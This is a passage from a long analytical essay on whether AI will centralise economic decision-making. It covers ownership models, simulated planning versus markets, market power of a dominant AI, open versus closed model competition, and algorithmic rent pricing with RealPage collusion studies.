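| Headquarters | 20 | 10 |
| The managers | 16 | 16 |

AI makes local knowledge transferable, which moves the firm from the right-hand column to the left. Central ownership then becomes better because λ is above the threshold of 1.6. If coordination were worth less, say λ = 1.5, the top left entry would be 15, and local ownership might remain better even after headquarters had learned everything.

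The surplus in this model includes gains to headquarters and the managers, but not gains or losses to customers. If the two cafés were the only ones in town, joint control would let them raise prices, and the extra profit would count towards λ. The nine firms in the opening section gained from joint control in this way, at their buyers' expense. A high λ can therefore make central ownership more profitable for the firm but worse for society.

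The managers' efforts also still matter in the model after AI has extracted their knowledge. If an AI did all their learning too, nobody would have to reward them for it, and the model's strongest argument for local ownership would disappear.

### More managers than headquarters can handle

Even if headquarters could obtain all the local knowledge, it might not be able to process it all. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to N managers and a headquarters that can handle only K of their cafés. With central ownership, the cafés that headquarters can't handle gain nothing from working with it.

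A manager still joins before headquarters half the time, and joins last with probability 1/(N + 1). The remaining probability is

$$\Phi = \frac{N-1}{2(N+1)}.$$

With central ownership, the terms that depend on ownership add up to $KΦλv$ over all the managers. With local ownership, they add up to $N(Φv + αv/2)$. Central ownership is therefore better if

$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \alpha\,\frac{N+1}{N-1}\right).$$

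With ten cafés and α = 0.2, the threshold is about 2.49 if headquarters can handle five cafés and 1.24 if it can handle all ten. In the second case, central ownership of all ten would be worthwhile even if coordination made effort only 25% more valuable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K because models can take in more of a firm's records at once, look up what they need and work faster.

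The formula also assumes that part of the group can coordinate only if headquarters owns the cafés. But independent cafés could coordinate through a headquarters they don't belong to, as members of a buying group do. A manager would then miss the benefits of coordination only by joining straight after headquarters, before any other café, which happens in one of N(N + 1) orders. If headquarters can handle every café, the condition becomes

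$$\lambda > 1 + \frac{\alpha N(N+1)}{2}.$$

For the same ten cafés, this threshold is 12, so the managers' incentives would no longer favour central ownership unless coordination were extremely valuable. Headquarters' own investment could still justify central ownership at a lower λ. The case for it therefore depends heavily on whether separate owners can get the same coordination through a contract or a platform.

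### Knowledge can also flow outwards

In a published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Avi Goldfarb argues that headquarters often holds a franchise's most valuable tacit knowledge, such as how to market a product and manage suppliers, while the manual already spells out many local decisions. AI could give a café owner the forecasting and stock control that only a large company could once afford. Amazon's marketplace and Shopify already provide small sellers with payments, logistics and data analysis while leaving business decisions to them.

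In the model's terms, Goldfarb expects α to rise. If AI let café owners realise 80% of the value of their effort on their own, instead of 20%, the threshold for central ownership with two cafés would rise from 1.6 to 3.4. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could flow outwards from headquarters, but think central ownership would still prevail where the cafés depend heavily on each other. Goldfarb and they therefore disagree about whether the value of coordination will grow faster than the ability of small firms to manage alone.

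Goldfarb's optimism depends on many people having access to powerful AI. Earlier technologies spread quickly, and 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024. But if independent owners all relied on one company's model, that company might gain much of the power that headquarters had lost. Goldfarb expects competition between several models, including open ones, to limit that power. But wide access would also give more people tools for cyberattacks and disinformation.

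Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe other limits to centralisation. Some decisions can't wait for a reply from a distant computer. Traders put their machines next to the exchange, and a rover on Mars has to steer itself because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. AI systems may also do badly on rare cases with little data, such as unusual diseases, although Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect this weakness to shrink. Laws can block mergers, keep data within a country or require human oversight in courts and hospitals. People may also want a human judge or therapist even if a machine would do as well.

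Delay is a reason to make decisions locally, but not to have many independent decision-makers. A trading company with computers beside five exchanges still has one objective. A sole decision-maker could likewise put a copy of itself in every café, where it would be the "man on the spot". The copies might coordinate badly, as identical agents did in the experiments, but they wouldn't have to bargain over profits. Hayek's point about time and place therefore doesn't show that an AI should leave ownership to people. The arguments from effort and discovery are better reasons for separate ownership, because they depend on people gaining from their own work and backing their own beliefs.

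### Have computers made firms larger?

The café model implies that AI should lead to larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of all three, mostly in American retailing. In the 1980s, software at Mrs. Fields Cookies headquarters set when each shop mixed dough, baked and handed out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central staff decided what each store would stock.

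National statistics show a similar trend. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of sales in the 1970s and have more than 40% now. Single-location shops fell from about half of retail activity in 1977 to a third in 2007. Across the private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest more in information technology have also grown larger, and heavy spending on software tends to come before gains in market share.

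Very little of this evidence is about AI. Most of the changes began decades before language models, so they show at most that earlier computers favoured large firms. They don't prove even that, because a firm that expects to grow has reason to buy software first, whether or not the software causes the growth. Roll-ups, in which private-equity investors buy and merge many small businesses, also increase concentration, and their causes include cheap finance as well as better information.

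Concentration is also different from central decision-making. A national chain can let its managers choose their stock, and a small firm's owner can decide everything. Of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence, only the case studies directly show where managers lost the power to decide, and these cover two companies that may be unusual. Most of the rise in national retail concentration since 1990 came from chains expanding into new areas, and national figures don't measure how many shops a particular customer can choose from.

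The results even depend on how one measures size, because the firms that invested heavily in technology grew much more in sales than in staff. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicts billion-dollar companies with one employee. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention this as a sign that AI may amplify concentration, but Goldfarb thinks it could equally mean radical decentralisation. A thousand such companies would replace large hierarchies with many independent owners, while a single one that dominated its industry would increase concentration.

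Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI. They suggest testing whether firms that adopt AI later take decisions away from local managers, and whether industries that use more AI become more concentrated. The first test would be more useful because it measures who decides instead of inferring it from the size of firms. They also expect the trend to be uneven, since local decisions may work better in periods of rapid change. They warn that economic centralisation can concentrate political power.

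### A planner against simulated markets

A simulation can compare planning with markets directly, but the result depends on how its designer models each. Fernández Salguero simulated economies with 150 sectors and 140 firms facing problems such as corruption, cyberattacks and damaged transport. The simulation set the same demands for a central planner, an ordinary market and a "meta-market" with extra hedging and smoother price changes.

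A separate program scored each system's losses on eleven measures, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and pollution, and combined them using 25 sets of weights. In the ten main economies, the average loss was 0.10 for the planner, 0.27 for the meta-market and 0.31 for the ordinary market. The planner had lower losses than both markets in every one of these economies and in 100 others. A program searched for conditions under which the meta-market would win and found none, although the meta-market came close when capacity was scarce.

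Fernández Salguero says the simulation's design favoured the planner, and so doesn't take these results as evidence that planning is better. The simulation assigned each firm to a sector at random, which left 61 of the 150 sectors in a typical economy without a firm. No firm could enter an empty sector, however profitable it would have been. The planner set a production target for every sector and didn't have to pay to build new factories.

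The planner also had the exact production matrix, every sector's capacity and the list of essential goods. Its only important uncertainty was demand, which it estimated with an average error of about 3%. It even received a summary of the hidden local information that Hayek thought no planner could obtain. The firms did not use the production matrix, so they did not have to buy inputs, but they also could not anticipate shortages further down the supply chain.

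Some of the scoring also favored the planner, which automatically got a perfect score for respecting people's rights. The planner had a rule to meet at least 94% of the demand for essential goods when capacity allowed, and the scoring gave those goods extra weight. The markets had no emergency reserves or rationing. In a simulated fuel crisis, the planner left 8% of essential demand unmet, compared with 78% for the ordinary market. Fernández Salguero attributes the difference to the priority rule, which a government could also apply in a market economy.

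The program even counted goods that the planned economy would have used up in production. In the steel example, it would have counted 100 tonnes as the planner's output for final users, although coal mining needed 10 of them.

The simulation therefore avoided most of the problems of collecting facts and left out discovery almost entirely. Firms could not invent products or find cheaper methods, and innovation appeared only as a penalty that grew with disruption. Fernández Salguero proposes a version in which both sides buy inputs through the same production network, learn from limited information and pay for new capacity, and expects the planner to win less often there.

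## A dominant AI among smaller competitors and trading partners

Fernández Salguero's simulation compared a planner that ran everything with markets in which no firm was dominant. An advanced AI might instead dominate competitors and trading partners that still make their own decisions. The outcome then depends heavily on what they can do without the AI.

### Moving first

Suppose a dominant AI and one smaller firm serve the market from the opening section, where the price is 120 − Q and each unit costs 20. The AI chooses its output first, and the smaller firm sees that choice before choosing its own output. Heinrich von Stackelberg described this kind of leadership in 1934.

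If the leader makes $L$ units, a follower that makes $q$ earns $q(100 - L - q)$, so its best choice is $q = (100 - L)/2$. The leader can work this out in advance. Its margin on each unit will be (100 − L)/2, so it chooses $L$ to maximise

$$\frac{L(100 - L)}{2},$$

which gives 50. The follower then makes 25, and the price is 45.

| | Output | Price | Profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
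| Two equal rivals | 33.3 each | 53.3 | 1,111 each | 2,222 |
| Leader and follower | 50 and 25 | 45 | 1,250 and 625 | 2,813 |
| One firm alone | 50 | 70 | 2,500 | 1,250 |

The leader produces as much as a monopolist would, but the follower's 25 units bring the price down from 70 to 45. Compared with a market of two equal rivals, leadership mostly hurts the follower and leaves buyers better off. With eight followers, the leader still produces 50 units and the price drops to about 25.6, below the 30 that nine equal firms charged.

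The leader's advantage depends on its commitment to its chosen output. Once the follower has settled on 25 units, the leader would earn more by cutting its output from 50 to 37.5. A follower that expected this cut would produce more than 25 units in the first place. A factory already running at 50 makes the leader's choice believable, but an AI that can revise its output every hour may gain nothing by announcing it first.

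Entry costs can matter more to buyers than who moves first. Suppose the follower has to spend 500 on a factory before it can produce. If the leader made 50 units, the follower would still enter, because it would earn 625, enough to cover the factory. But if the leader made slightly more than 55.3 units, the follower could no longer recover the 500 and would stay out. The price would be about 64.7, and the leader would earn about 2,472, almost as much as a monopolist without potential rivals. Buyers' surplus would fall to about 1,528.

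### Rivals that sell nothing

A dominant AI may also have lower costs than anyone else. Suppose it can make each unit at no cost, while ordinary firms can supply any amount at a cost of 40 per unit. Without competitors, the AI would maximise its profit, $P(120 - P)$, by charging 60. But at any price above 40, the other firms would undercut it and take its customers, so it charges just under 40 and makes every sale, a strategy economists call limit pricing.

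| | Price | AI's profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary firms only | 40 | – | 3,200 |
| AI with ordinary firms as rivals | 40 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| AI alone | 60 | 3,600 | 1,800 |

The rivals sell nothing, but their presence is worth 1,400 to buyers. Market share is a poor guide here because the AI has the whole market with or without rivals. While the price stays at 40, buyers get no benefit from the AI's lower cost, since competition among the ordinary firms would have given them the same price. If the AI's arrival drives those firms out of the market, buyers end up worse off than they would have been without the AI.

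The rivals can hold the AI's price at 40 even if they can't supply everyone. If they could make only 7 units between them, the AI would earn 3,192 by letting them sell those units and charging 56.5, slightly less than the 3,200 it would earn by charging 40. But the rivals sell nothing when the AI charges 40, so they need some other reason to stay in business. The AI would gain 400 if they left, so it could afford to pay them something to leave, although buyers would lose far more than the AI gained.

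Rivals also stop limiting the AI's price if their costs are too high. With costs above 60, they couldn't undercut its monopoly price, so the AI would be free to charge it. Buyers would still pay less than the ordinary firms used to charge.

### Deals among many small traders

So far, the AI has sold to everyone at one price. Economists use the core to study what happens when people can make any deals they like. The core is the set of allocations that no group could improve on by trading only among themselves.

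Suppose some traders each own one unit of fuel, and an equal number each own one unit of food. A trader with $x$ units of fuel and $y$ units of food gets a utility of $\sqrt{xy}$, so neither good is useful without the other. At competitive prices, the goods trade one for one, and everyone ends up with half a unit of each and a utility of 0.5.

With only one trader of each kind, any efficient division is in the core, even one that gives the food owner everything. With two of each, suppose each fuel owner gets 0.3 and each food owner gets 0.7. The two fuel owners could leave with one food owner. Their two units of fuel and one of food could produce a total utility of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, more than the 1.3 the three get now. To prevent this, each fuel owner must get at least 0.414. The same reasoning applied to the food owners means each fuel owner can get at most 0.586. With ten of each,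 the range shrinks to between 0.487 and 0.513.

Francis Edgeworth suggested in 1881 that large markets would always work this way. As *The Edgeworth Conjecture* explains, Gerard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved in 1963 that if one keeps duplicating all the traders in an economy, only competitive equilibria always remain in the core. The version in Starr (2010) assumes that people strictly prefer mixtures to extremes and start with some of every good, though the fuel and food example doesn't need the second assumption. *Markets with a Continuum of Traders* (Aumann, 1964) shows that the core and the competitive outcomes match exactly when there are so many traders that each is negligible, like a point on a line.

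These results help explain why competitive prices might arise even when nobody has to accept a given price. Traders who get a bad deal can find others willing to offer a better one.

### When one trader is large

Now suppose one AI owns all the fuel, one unit in total, and a vast number of small traders share one unit of food. The food owners can get fuel only from the AI, but the AI can trade with any group of them and exclude the rest. The core therefore ranges from the competitive result, which gives the AI a utility of 0.5, to one that gives it 1 and the food owners nothing.

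Shitovitz (1973) proved in *Oligopoly in Markets with a Continuum of Traders* that in the core of any market with some large traders and a continuum of small ones, small traders never end up with goods worth more than those they started with, and may end up with goods worth less. But Shitovitz also found that large traders lose their advantage completely if there are at least two of them, all with the same convex preferences and owning goods in the same proportions. The core then contains only competitive allocations, even if the large traders differ in size. If two such AIs owned 99% and 1% of the fuel, the food owners would still get the competitive result.

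Even a single large trader may have no advantage in the core. *An Equivalence Theorem for the Core of an Economy* (Gabszewicz and Mertens, 1971) groups traders with the same preferences and the same mix of goods into types. It shows that the core is competitive if the large traders' shares of each type, added across all types, total at most 1, or less than 1 when there is only one large trader. An AI with 99% of the fuel would therefore have no advantage if small owners with the same tastes held the rest.

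It's hard to believe that real markets work this way, and HET Website's *Atoms Revisited* explains why the result is odd. Suppose a hotel with a hundred rooms charges $100 a night and a hotel with three rooms charges $50. This outcome isn't in the core, because the small hotel could drop its three guests and offer their rooms to three of the big hotel's guests for $70. In reality, the big hotel would take in the three displaced guests and keep charging about $100, but the definition of the core leaves out this response. Small rivals offer much weaker protection when they can't expand.

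The core can also understate a large trader's power. Shitovitz asked whether a lone large trader could ever do worse in the core than at its worst competitive equilibrium. According to *Antitrust in the Edgeworth Box* (Busetto, Codognato and colleagues, 2023), Aumann replied in 1973 with three examples in which it does. Aumann thought the examples showed a flaw in using the core to study monopoly, because a monopolist that sets prices can always choose the competitive ones.

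*Advantageous monopolies* (1977) shows that if all small traders are of one type, this reversal cannot happen in any core allocation that treats them equally. If those traders also have homogeneous preferences (roughly, scaling up everything they have doesn't change the mix of goods they want), it cannot happen in any core allocation. The fuel and food example meets this last condition, so the AI gets at least 0.5.

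Busetto and colleagues analyse a market in which a monopolist chooses how much to sell and small traders then buy at the price that clears the market. Under their assumptions, the monopolist never does worse than it would at a competitive equilibrium. The first two rows of the table come from one of their examples, and the third row shows the monopolist's best result in the core of the same market.

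| | Monopolist's utility | Each small trader's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive prices | 0.81 | 1.40 |
| Monopolist restricts its sales | 0.88 | 1.25 |
| Best core outcome for the monopolist | 1.10 | 1.00 |

A small trader who refused to trade would also have a utility of 1.00. A monopolist that has to offer everyone the same price leaves small traders some of the gains. If it can make a separate deal with each of them, it can leave them with no more than their outside option, as the self-serving AI did with its buyer and seller.

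### A model in which superintelligence is useless to people

In all these examples, the dominant trader wants something that others have. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens if a powerful AI can supply itself better than people can supply it.

Each agent in their model, human or AI, repeatedly divides its money in fixed proportions between producing for itself and buying from others. The total amount of money never changes. An agent keeps the money it spends on itself, but gets back what it spends elsewhere only if others buy from it. Agents care only about their average utility in the very long run. The researchers calculate this average using a Markov chain, a standard way to find where repeated flows settle.

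With two agents, suppose A spends a share $p$ of its money on B, and B spends a share $q$ on A. A gets utility $a$ from each dollar it spends on itself and $b$ from each dollar it spends on B. Its long-run utility is

$$\frac{q}{p+q}\,\bigl[pb + (1-p)a\bigr],$$

where the fraction in front is A's share of all the money.

Suppose B spends everything on A. If A also spends everything on B, each holds half the money and A gets $b/2$. If A buys nothing from B, it ends up with all the money and gets $a$. Buying is therefore worthwhile for A only if B's products are at least twice as good per dollar as A's own. Unless the equivalent condition holds for both agents, the only equilibrium is no trade. Even if it does, no trade is still an equilibrium, because an agent that buys while the other doesn't eventually loses all its money.

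The loss from not trading can be large. Suppose two agents start with half the money each, and each agent's products are worth 1.8 per dollar to the other and 1 to itself. Full trade gives each 0.9, while no trade gives each only 0.5. But neither would keep its side of the trade, for much the same reason that both players in Nash's dilemma choose the worse action.

The paper describes a market with two powerful AIs and two people, where every buyer gets more per dollar from either AI than from either person. An AI could do better by buying from itself than from a person, and it would also keep the money. So the AIs buy nothing from people, and people who bought from the AIs would eventually run out of money. In every equilibrium, people and AIs don't trade with each other, however useful the AIs' products are.

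This conclusion assumes that what a dollar buys from each seller never changes. In a real market, people who couldn't sell their services would cut their prices. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or cook 10 meals in an hour, and a cook can write one report or make five meals. To make a meal, the AI gives up ten reports, while the cook gives up only a fifth of a report. If they trade one report for each meal, both gain, even though the AI is faster at both tasks. Economists call this comparative advantage. It applies only if the AI's time is scarce, and even then the cook's pay might be too low to live on.

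The focus on the very long run matters just as much. Suppose a person spends 1% of their money each period on an AI whose products are 100 times better per dollar than their own, and the money never comes back. Their utility almost doubles at first and takes about 69 periods to fall back to its original level. The model treats this the same as losing all the money at once, because the long-run average is zero in both cases. Yet the spending would be worthwhile for anyone who values each period less than 99% as much as the one before. Cai and colleagues plan to add such discounting, as well as a growing money supply.

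The model also has no shareholders, taxes or wages, any of which could return money from an AI to people. But it may be too optimistic in assuming that AIs take nothing people need, which lets people go on trading with each other as before. If AIs bid up the price of land or electricity, people could become poorer even if they bought nothing from the AIs. The model's conclusion that people need something to offer that the AI cannot provide more cheaply for itself depends less on these assumptions. Whether people have something to offer also affects their political leverage.

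### Is one developer pulling away?

As of December 2026, no AI developer is far ahead of the others. Interconnects, a publication about AI models, counts four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. Many more companies release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

Open models are probably the best test of how much protection weaker rivals offer, because any company with enough hardware can sell access to them. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, the engineer Sebastian Raschka found that leading open models were generally two to six months behind closed ones at release. On December 3, the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the index he used. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which a closed model had reached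 93 days earlier.

Other estimates of the lag vary with the test. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found open-weight models four to seven months behind in hacking skills, down from six to ten for most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* estimated a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be closer to the truth, since developers can tune their models to public tests.

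Closed models' lead over open models narrowed and then widened again. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated the lead at 8 percentage points in January 2024, almost nothing in February 2025 and 3.3 points in its July 2026 report, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*.

Competitors that lag by a few months limit what a leading developer can charge, but perhaps only loosely. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that in September the best open model scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on a widely used index and cost 30% as much. Customers who still paid for the closed model must have valued something the index missed, such as reliability. Closed providers took 96% of the revenue on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, between May and September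 2025. As with limit pricing, we can't tell from this figure alone whether customers lacked alternatives.

Running the best open models takes a lot of hardware. Mozilla's configuration for Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, needs at least 64 specialised chips. The best open model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top. Most small firms would therefore have to rent access from a hosting company, though they could choose among several.

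New competitors can still enter the market. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that in July 2026, Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to lead a popular coding ranking. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, Chinese models' share of the text that businesses processed through OpenRouter rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026.

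But open developers, like the rivals that sold nothing, protect customers without earning much from it. Some still release open models for other reasons, according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk described in @IT. Nvidia wants to sell chips, Alibaba and Google want cloud customers, and the Chinese government supports several developers. These motives may not last. Meta has moved from open models to closed ones, Moonshot has tightened its licence, and the White House has suggested barring American firms from using Chinese models. Companies can keep running the open models they have already downloaded, but those models would become a weaker alternative as closed ones improved.

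A leader could also pull away by learning from its own customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) says closed developers could dominate in training on user feedback. Raschka's comparison covers only released models, so it would not show whether a developer had kept its best system for its own research. If AI speeds up research, the same lag in months will mean a larger gap in ability. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At that pace, a four-month lag would equal more than three years of progress at the old rate. The paper recommends keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties.

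## One pricing algorithm serving competing firms

In some markets, one company's software recommends prices to many competing firms, though no AI sets prices for a whole economy. The best-documented example is American apartment rents. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) reports that by 2023 RealPage's software was suggesting rents for about 4.2 million apartments. Landlords can change or ignore these suggestions, but managers reportedly accept 80 to 90% of them. Some hotels and petrol stations use similar services.

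RealPage is a common adviser, because its customers still own their buildings and nominally compete for tenants. How a software developer makes its money determines whether it would want to recommend the rents that a single owner of all those buildings would choose.

### A developer that sells recommendations

Harrington and Ortner (2025), in *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, model a developer that lives on licence fees. A very large number of firms sell similar products in many local areas. In each area, a firm sells

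$$a - bp + dP$$

units, where $p$ is its own price, $P$ is the average price of its rivals and $a$ is the strength of local demand. The developer can see $a$ in each area, but the firms can't. Each firm decides whether to pay the fee, and then whether to charge the recommended prices.

A defendant had retained Harrington in private litigation over the use of such a company. According to the paper, nobody connected with the litigation funded it or had a right to review it.

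Suppose b = 2, d = 1, each unit costs 10 to supply, and demand averages 100 when all prices are zero. A firm that takes its rivals' average price, P, as given maximises (p − 10)(100 − 2p + P), so it charges (120 + P)/4. If every firm does this, they all charge 40. A single owner of all the firms would set their prices together. Customers have less reason to leave when every price rises, so the owner would maximise (p − 10)(100 − p) and charge 55.

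Now suppose demand is 80 in half the areas and 120 in the other half. The table assumes that every firm in the developer's row subscribes and values future profit almost as much as current profit.

| Who sets prices | Price where demand is weak | Price where demand is strong | Profit per firm, before any fee | Buyers' surplus per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that can't see local demand | 40 | 40 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
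| Firms that each see local demand | 33.3 | 46.7 | 1,889 | 1,889 |
| Developer maximising its fees | 30 | 50 | 1,900 | 1,850 |
| One owner of all the firms | 45 | 65 | 2,125 | 1,063 |

The developer keeps the average price at 40, the same as independent firms would charge. Its fee can't exceed what a firm gains by subscribing, and high prices also benefit firms that don't subscribe. If the developer recommended the single owner's prices, each subscriber would earn 2,125 before paying the fee. A firm that refused to subscribe could charge 43.75 everywhere, take customers from its rivals and earn about 2,278, so nobody would pay for the software. Firms would still subscribe if the developer raised prices by less, but raising the average price to 45 would cut the maximum fee from 100 to about 72.

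Making prices more responsive to demand is a better way to increase the fee, because it raises subscribers' profits while a firm without the software still earns 1,800. The developer therefore makes prices vary more than well-informed rivals would. In this example, its prices rise and fall with demand as much as the single owner's, but are always 15 lower.

Subscribers have a small incentive to disobey. A firm told to charge 50 would earn slightly more by charging 47.5, as would one told to charge 30 by charging 32.5. In Harrington and Ortner's model, the developer deters this by permanently cutting off any firm that departs from its recommendations. The threat works only if firms gain from staying subscribed. If next period's profit counts 90% as much as this period's, the developer sets a fee of about 98.8, which leaves each firm a gain of about 1.1 per period.

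Buyers lose even though the average price hasn't changed, because prices are highest where people want to buy the most. Total surplus also falls, from 3,800 without the software to 3,750 with it, because prices differ even though a unit costs 10 to supply everywhere. Apartments may be different. Their number is fixed in the short run, so cutting rents quickly in a recession can fill homes that would otherwise stand empty.

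### An intermediary that serves the firms

In *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) instead assume the intermediary wants to maximise the firms' joint profit. In their main model, firms sell identical products, the cheapest firm gets all the customers, and everyone can see past prices. If one firm undercuts the others, they all charge no more than cost from then on. Only the intermediary can see how strong demand is, and it chooses how much to tell the firms.

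Suppose n firms share an industry profit of $\Pi$ this period and expect to share $V$ in each later period. A firm that undercuts slightly gets all of $\Pi$ once and nothing afterwards. If δ is how much next period's profit counts relative to this period's, nobody undercuts as long as

$$\Pi \le \frac{\delta V}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}.$$

Firms are most tempted to undercut the cartel when demand is high, because there is more profit to gain. If they could see demand, they would therefore have to lower the cartel's prices in a boom to keep it together. The intermediary can avoid most of these cuts by hiding how strong the boom is.

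For example, suppose two firms have no costs and buyers demand $s - p$ units in total at price $p$, where $s$ is equally likely to be anything from 80 to 120. A monopolist would charge $s/2$. If $\delta$ is about 0.545, the intermediary does best by revealing $s$ and recommending $s/2$ whenever $s$ is below 100. Above 100, it reveals only that $s$ is in that range and always recommends 55. This is more than the monopoly price of 51 when $s$ is 102, and less than the monopoly price of 60 when $s$ is 120. But if the firms could see that $s$ was 120, they would have to cut the price to about 34 to prevent undercutting. Hiding information never lowers the price, whatever the level of demand, so buyers lose.

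The developer's objective explains most of the difference in average prices between the two models. In Harrington and Ortner's market, the developer maximises its own fees and wants an average price of 40. With the same information, it would want 55 if it were maximising the firms' joint profit. But it couldn't get that price just by threatening to cut firms off, because they would earn more outside the scheme than inside it. It would need the firms to agree to subscribe, or to punish defectors with a price war, as they do in Sugaya and Wolitzky's model.

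Sugaya and Wolitzky single out a different contrast with Harrington and Ortner. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, the whole market's demand is uncertain, while in Harrington and Ortner's only local demand is uncertain and the local differences average out. This affects how much the intermediary should reveal, but it doesn't explain why the average price is competitive in one model but not the other. When Sugaya and Wolitzky allow for differentiated products with linear demand, they also find that the intermediary should reveal everything it knows, though it still uses that information to maximise joint profit.

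How prices vary with adoption may show which objective the software serves. Economic Policy's *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion* describes a test by Harrington for an unlawful agreement to adopt an algorithm. Under such an agreement, the algorithm's prices rise as more firms adopt it, and adopters charge more on average than other firms. Neither happens in the fee-maximising model. The objective also determines whether better forecasting is harmful. According to *Hub-and-Spoke Collusion With a Third-Party Pricing Algorithm*, the better a colluding company's algorithm responds to demand, the further it raises prices above the competitive level.

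Real people may follow advice to restrict competition even without a credible threat of punishment. *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants chose quantities, like the nine firms in the opening section. Their choices settled around a biased algorithmic recommendation, although they couldn't communicate and knew when the game would end. Knowing the end should have made it impossible to sustain cooperation by threatening later punishment.

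### American rents from 2005 to 2019

Calder-Wang and Kim combined annual rents and occupancy rates for apartment buildings in 50 American metropolitan areas with their own record of which management companies used pricing software, compiled from conference surveys, press releases and social media. By 2019 the data covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments, and about a quarter of the buildings used the software. Each of the 20 largest management companies ran at least some of the buildings that used it.

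Until 2017 there were two main pricing programs, RealPage's YieldStar and a rival called LRO. RealPage then bought LRO and went on to supply more than 95% of the users in the data. Ownership of the buildings was much less concentrated. The US Justice Department considers a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on a standard index. Ownership scored below 80 in each of the ten cities studied most closely, while use of pricing software in Seattle scored nearly 3,000.

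Calder-Wang and Kim first compared landlords who used the pricing software with non-users in the same city and quality range. In the recession of 2008 to 2010, users charged lower rents and had fewer empty apartments. In the recovery, they charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. The recession pattern is consistent with the software helping landlords respond faster to demand, whereas collusion would have raised rents and left more apartments empty.

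They then found that where more buildings in a neighbourhood used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. Faster responses to demand alone can't explain this, because they would move rents and occupancy in the same direction. Collusion could explain it, but so could higher costs in those neighbourhoods.

To separate costs from collusion, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how tenants in ten cities choose between apartments. If one building raises its rent by 1%, it typically loses about 3.3% of its tenants. If all the buildings in the data raise their rents by 1%, they lose only 1.3%, because many of the tenants who leave when a single building raises its rent move to another building in the data. Software that used the smaller figure would recommend much higher rents.

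Given these estimates, each theory of how landlords set rents implies a markup over cost. Subtracting that markup from the actual rent gives an implied cost. If the theory is correct, unexplained changes in that cost should be unrelated to things that affect markups but not costs, such as the number of similar buildings nearby. Calder-Wang and Kim used this to test whether each landlord was maximising its own profit or all users of the same program were maximising their joint profit.

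For 2009 to 2017, the joint-profit theory fit the data better for both programs. The test statistics were 2.93 for RealPage's own program and 2.67 for LRO (values above 1.96 are statistically significant). There was no significant evidence of coordination between users of different programs. The test can only show which theory fits better, so both could be wrong. It also can't show how the coordination came about. A developer might program it deliberately, but software that ignored how rivals respond could also recommend rents that are too high.

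If users of each program did maximise joint profit, this raised the average rent of their apartments by $24.90 a month in 2019, which is under 2% of the ten-city average of $1,431. Across 4.2 million apartments, that is about $1.25 billion a year, although the paper gives $1.5 billion. Calder-Wang and Kim's slides for a conference in the same month give $53 per apartment.

The two figures differ because the lower one assumes that RealPage's two programs still set rents separately after the merger, while the higher one assumes that RealPage maximises the joint profit of all its customers. The lower figure is a better estimate for 2019 because RealPage said the two programs did not share data, the merger had no measurable effect on rents, and the test for full coordination across the merged company was inconclusive. Both figures may be too low, because they leave out any increase in rents at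 buildings that don't use the software.

The rental evidence is mixed on Harrington's test. Rents charged by users of the software rose with the number of users nearby, which points to an agreement. But Sugaya and Wolitzky observe that, averaged over the whole period, adopting the software had little or no effect on rents relative to non-users, as Harrington and Ortner would expect if the developer maximises fees. This comparison can understate the effect of collusion, because non-users can also charge more when their rivals do.

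Sugaya and Wolitzky think RealPage fits their model fairly well. They cite the Justice Department's complaint, in which a RealPage executive describes "a greater good in everybody succeeding" instead of competing in a way that holds the industry back. The complaint also says that managers could accept recommendations in bulk but had to reject them one at a time, and that RealPage's advisers could take disagreements to a manager's superior. Sugaya and Wolitzky acknowledge that their model leaves out the majority of landlords, who don't use the software.

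### Shared information without collusion

Landlords who pool their data might change their rents even if they still compete fully, because they would know more about demand. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) develop a way to separate this effect from collusion. They work out which costs could explain the observed rents if landlords were competing, whatever information they had. If no plausible costs could explain the rents, they must depend on something beyond better information, such as the threat of a price war. Rents that better information could explain fall into what they call a "gray zone".

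This approach doesn't require knowing what RealPage told each landlord, a major advantage because outsiders can't see that information. But it uses an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's estimates of how tenants choose, so an error in those estimates would affect both studies.

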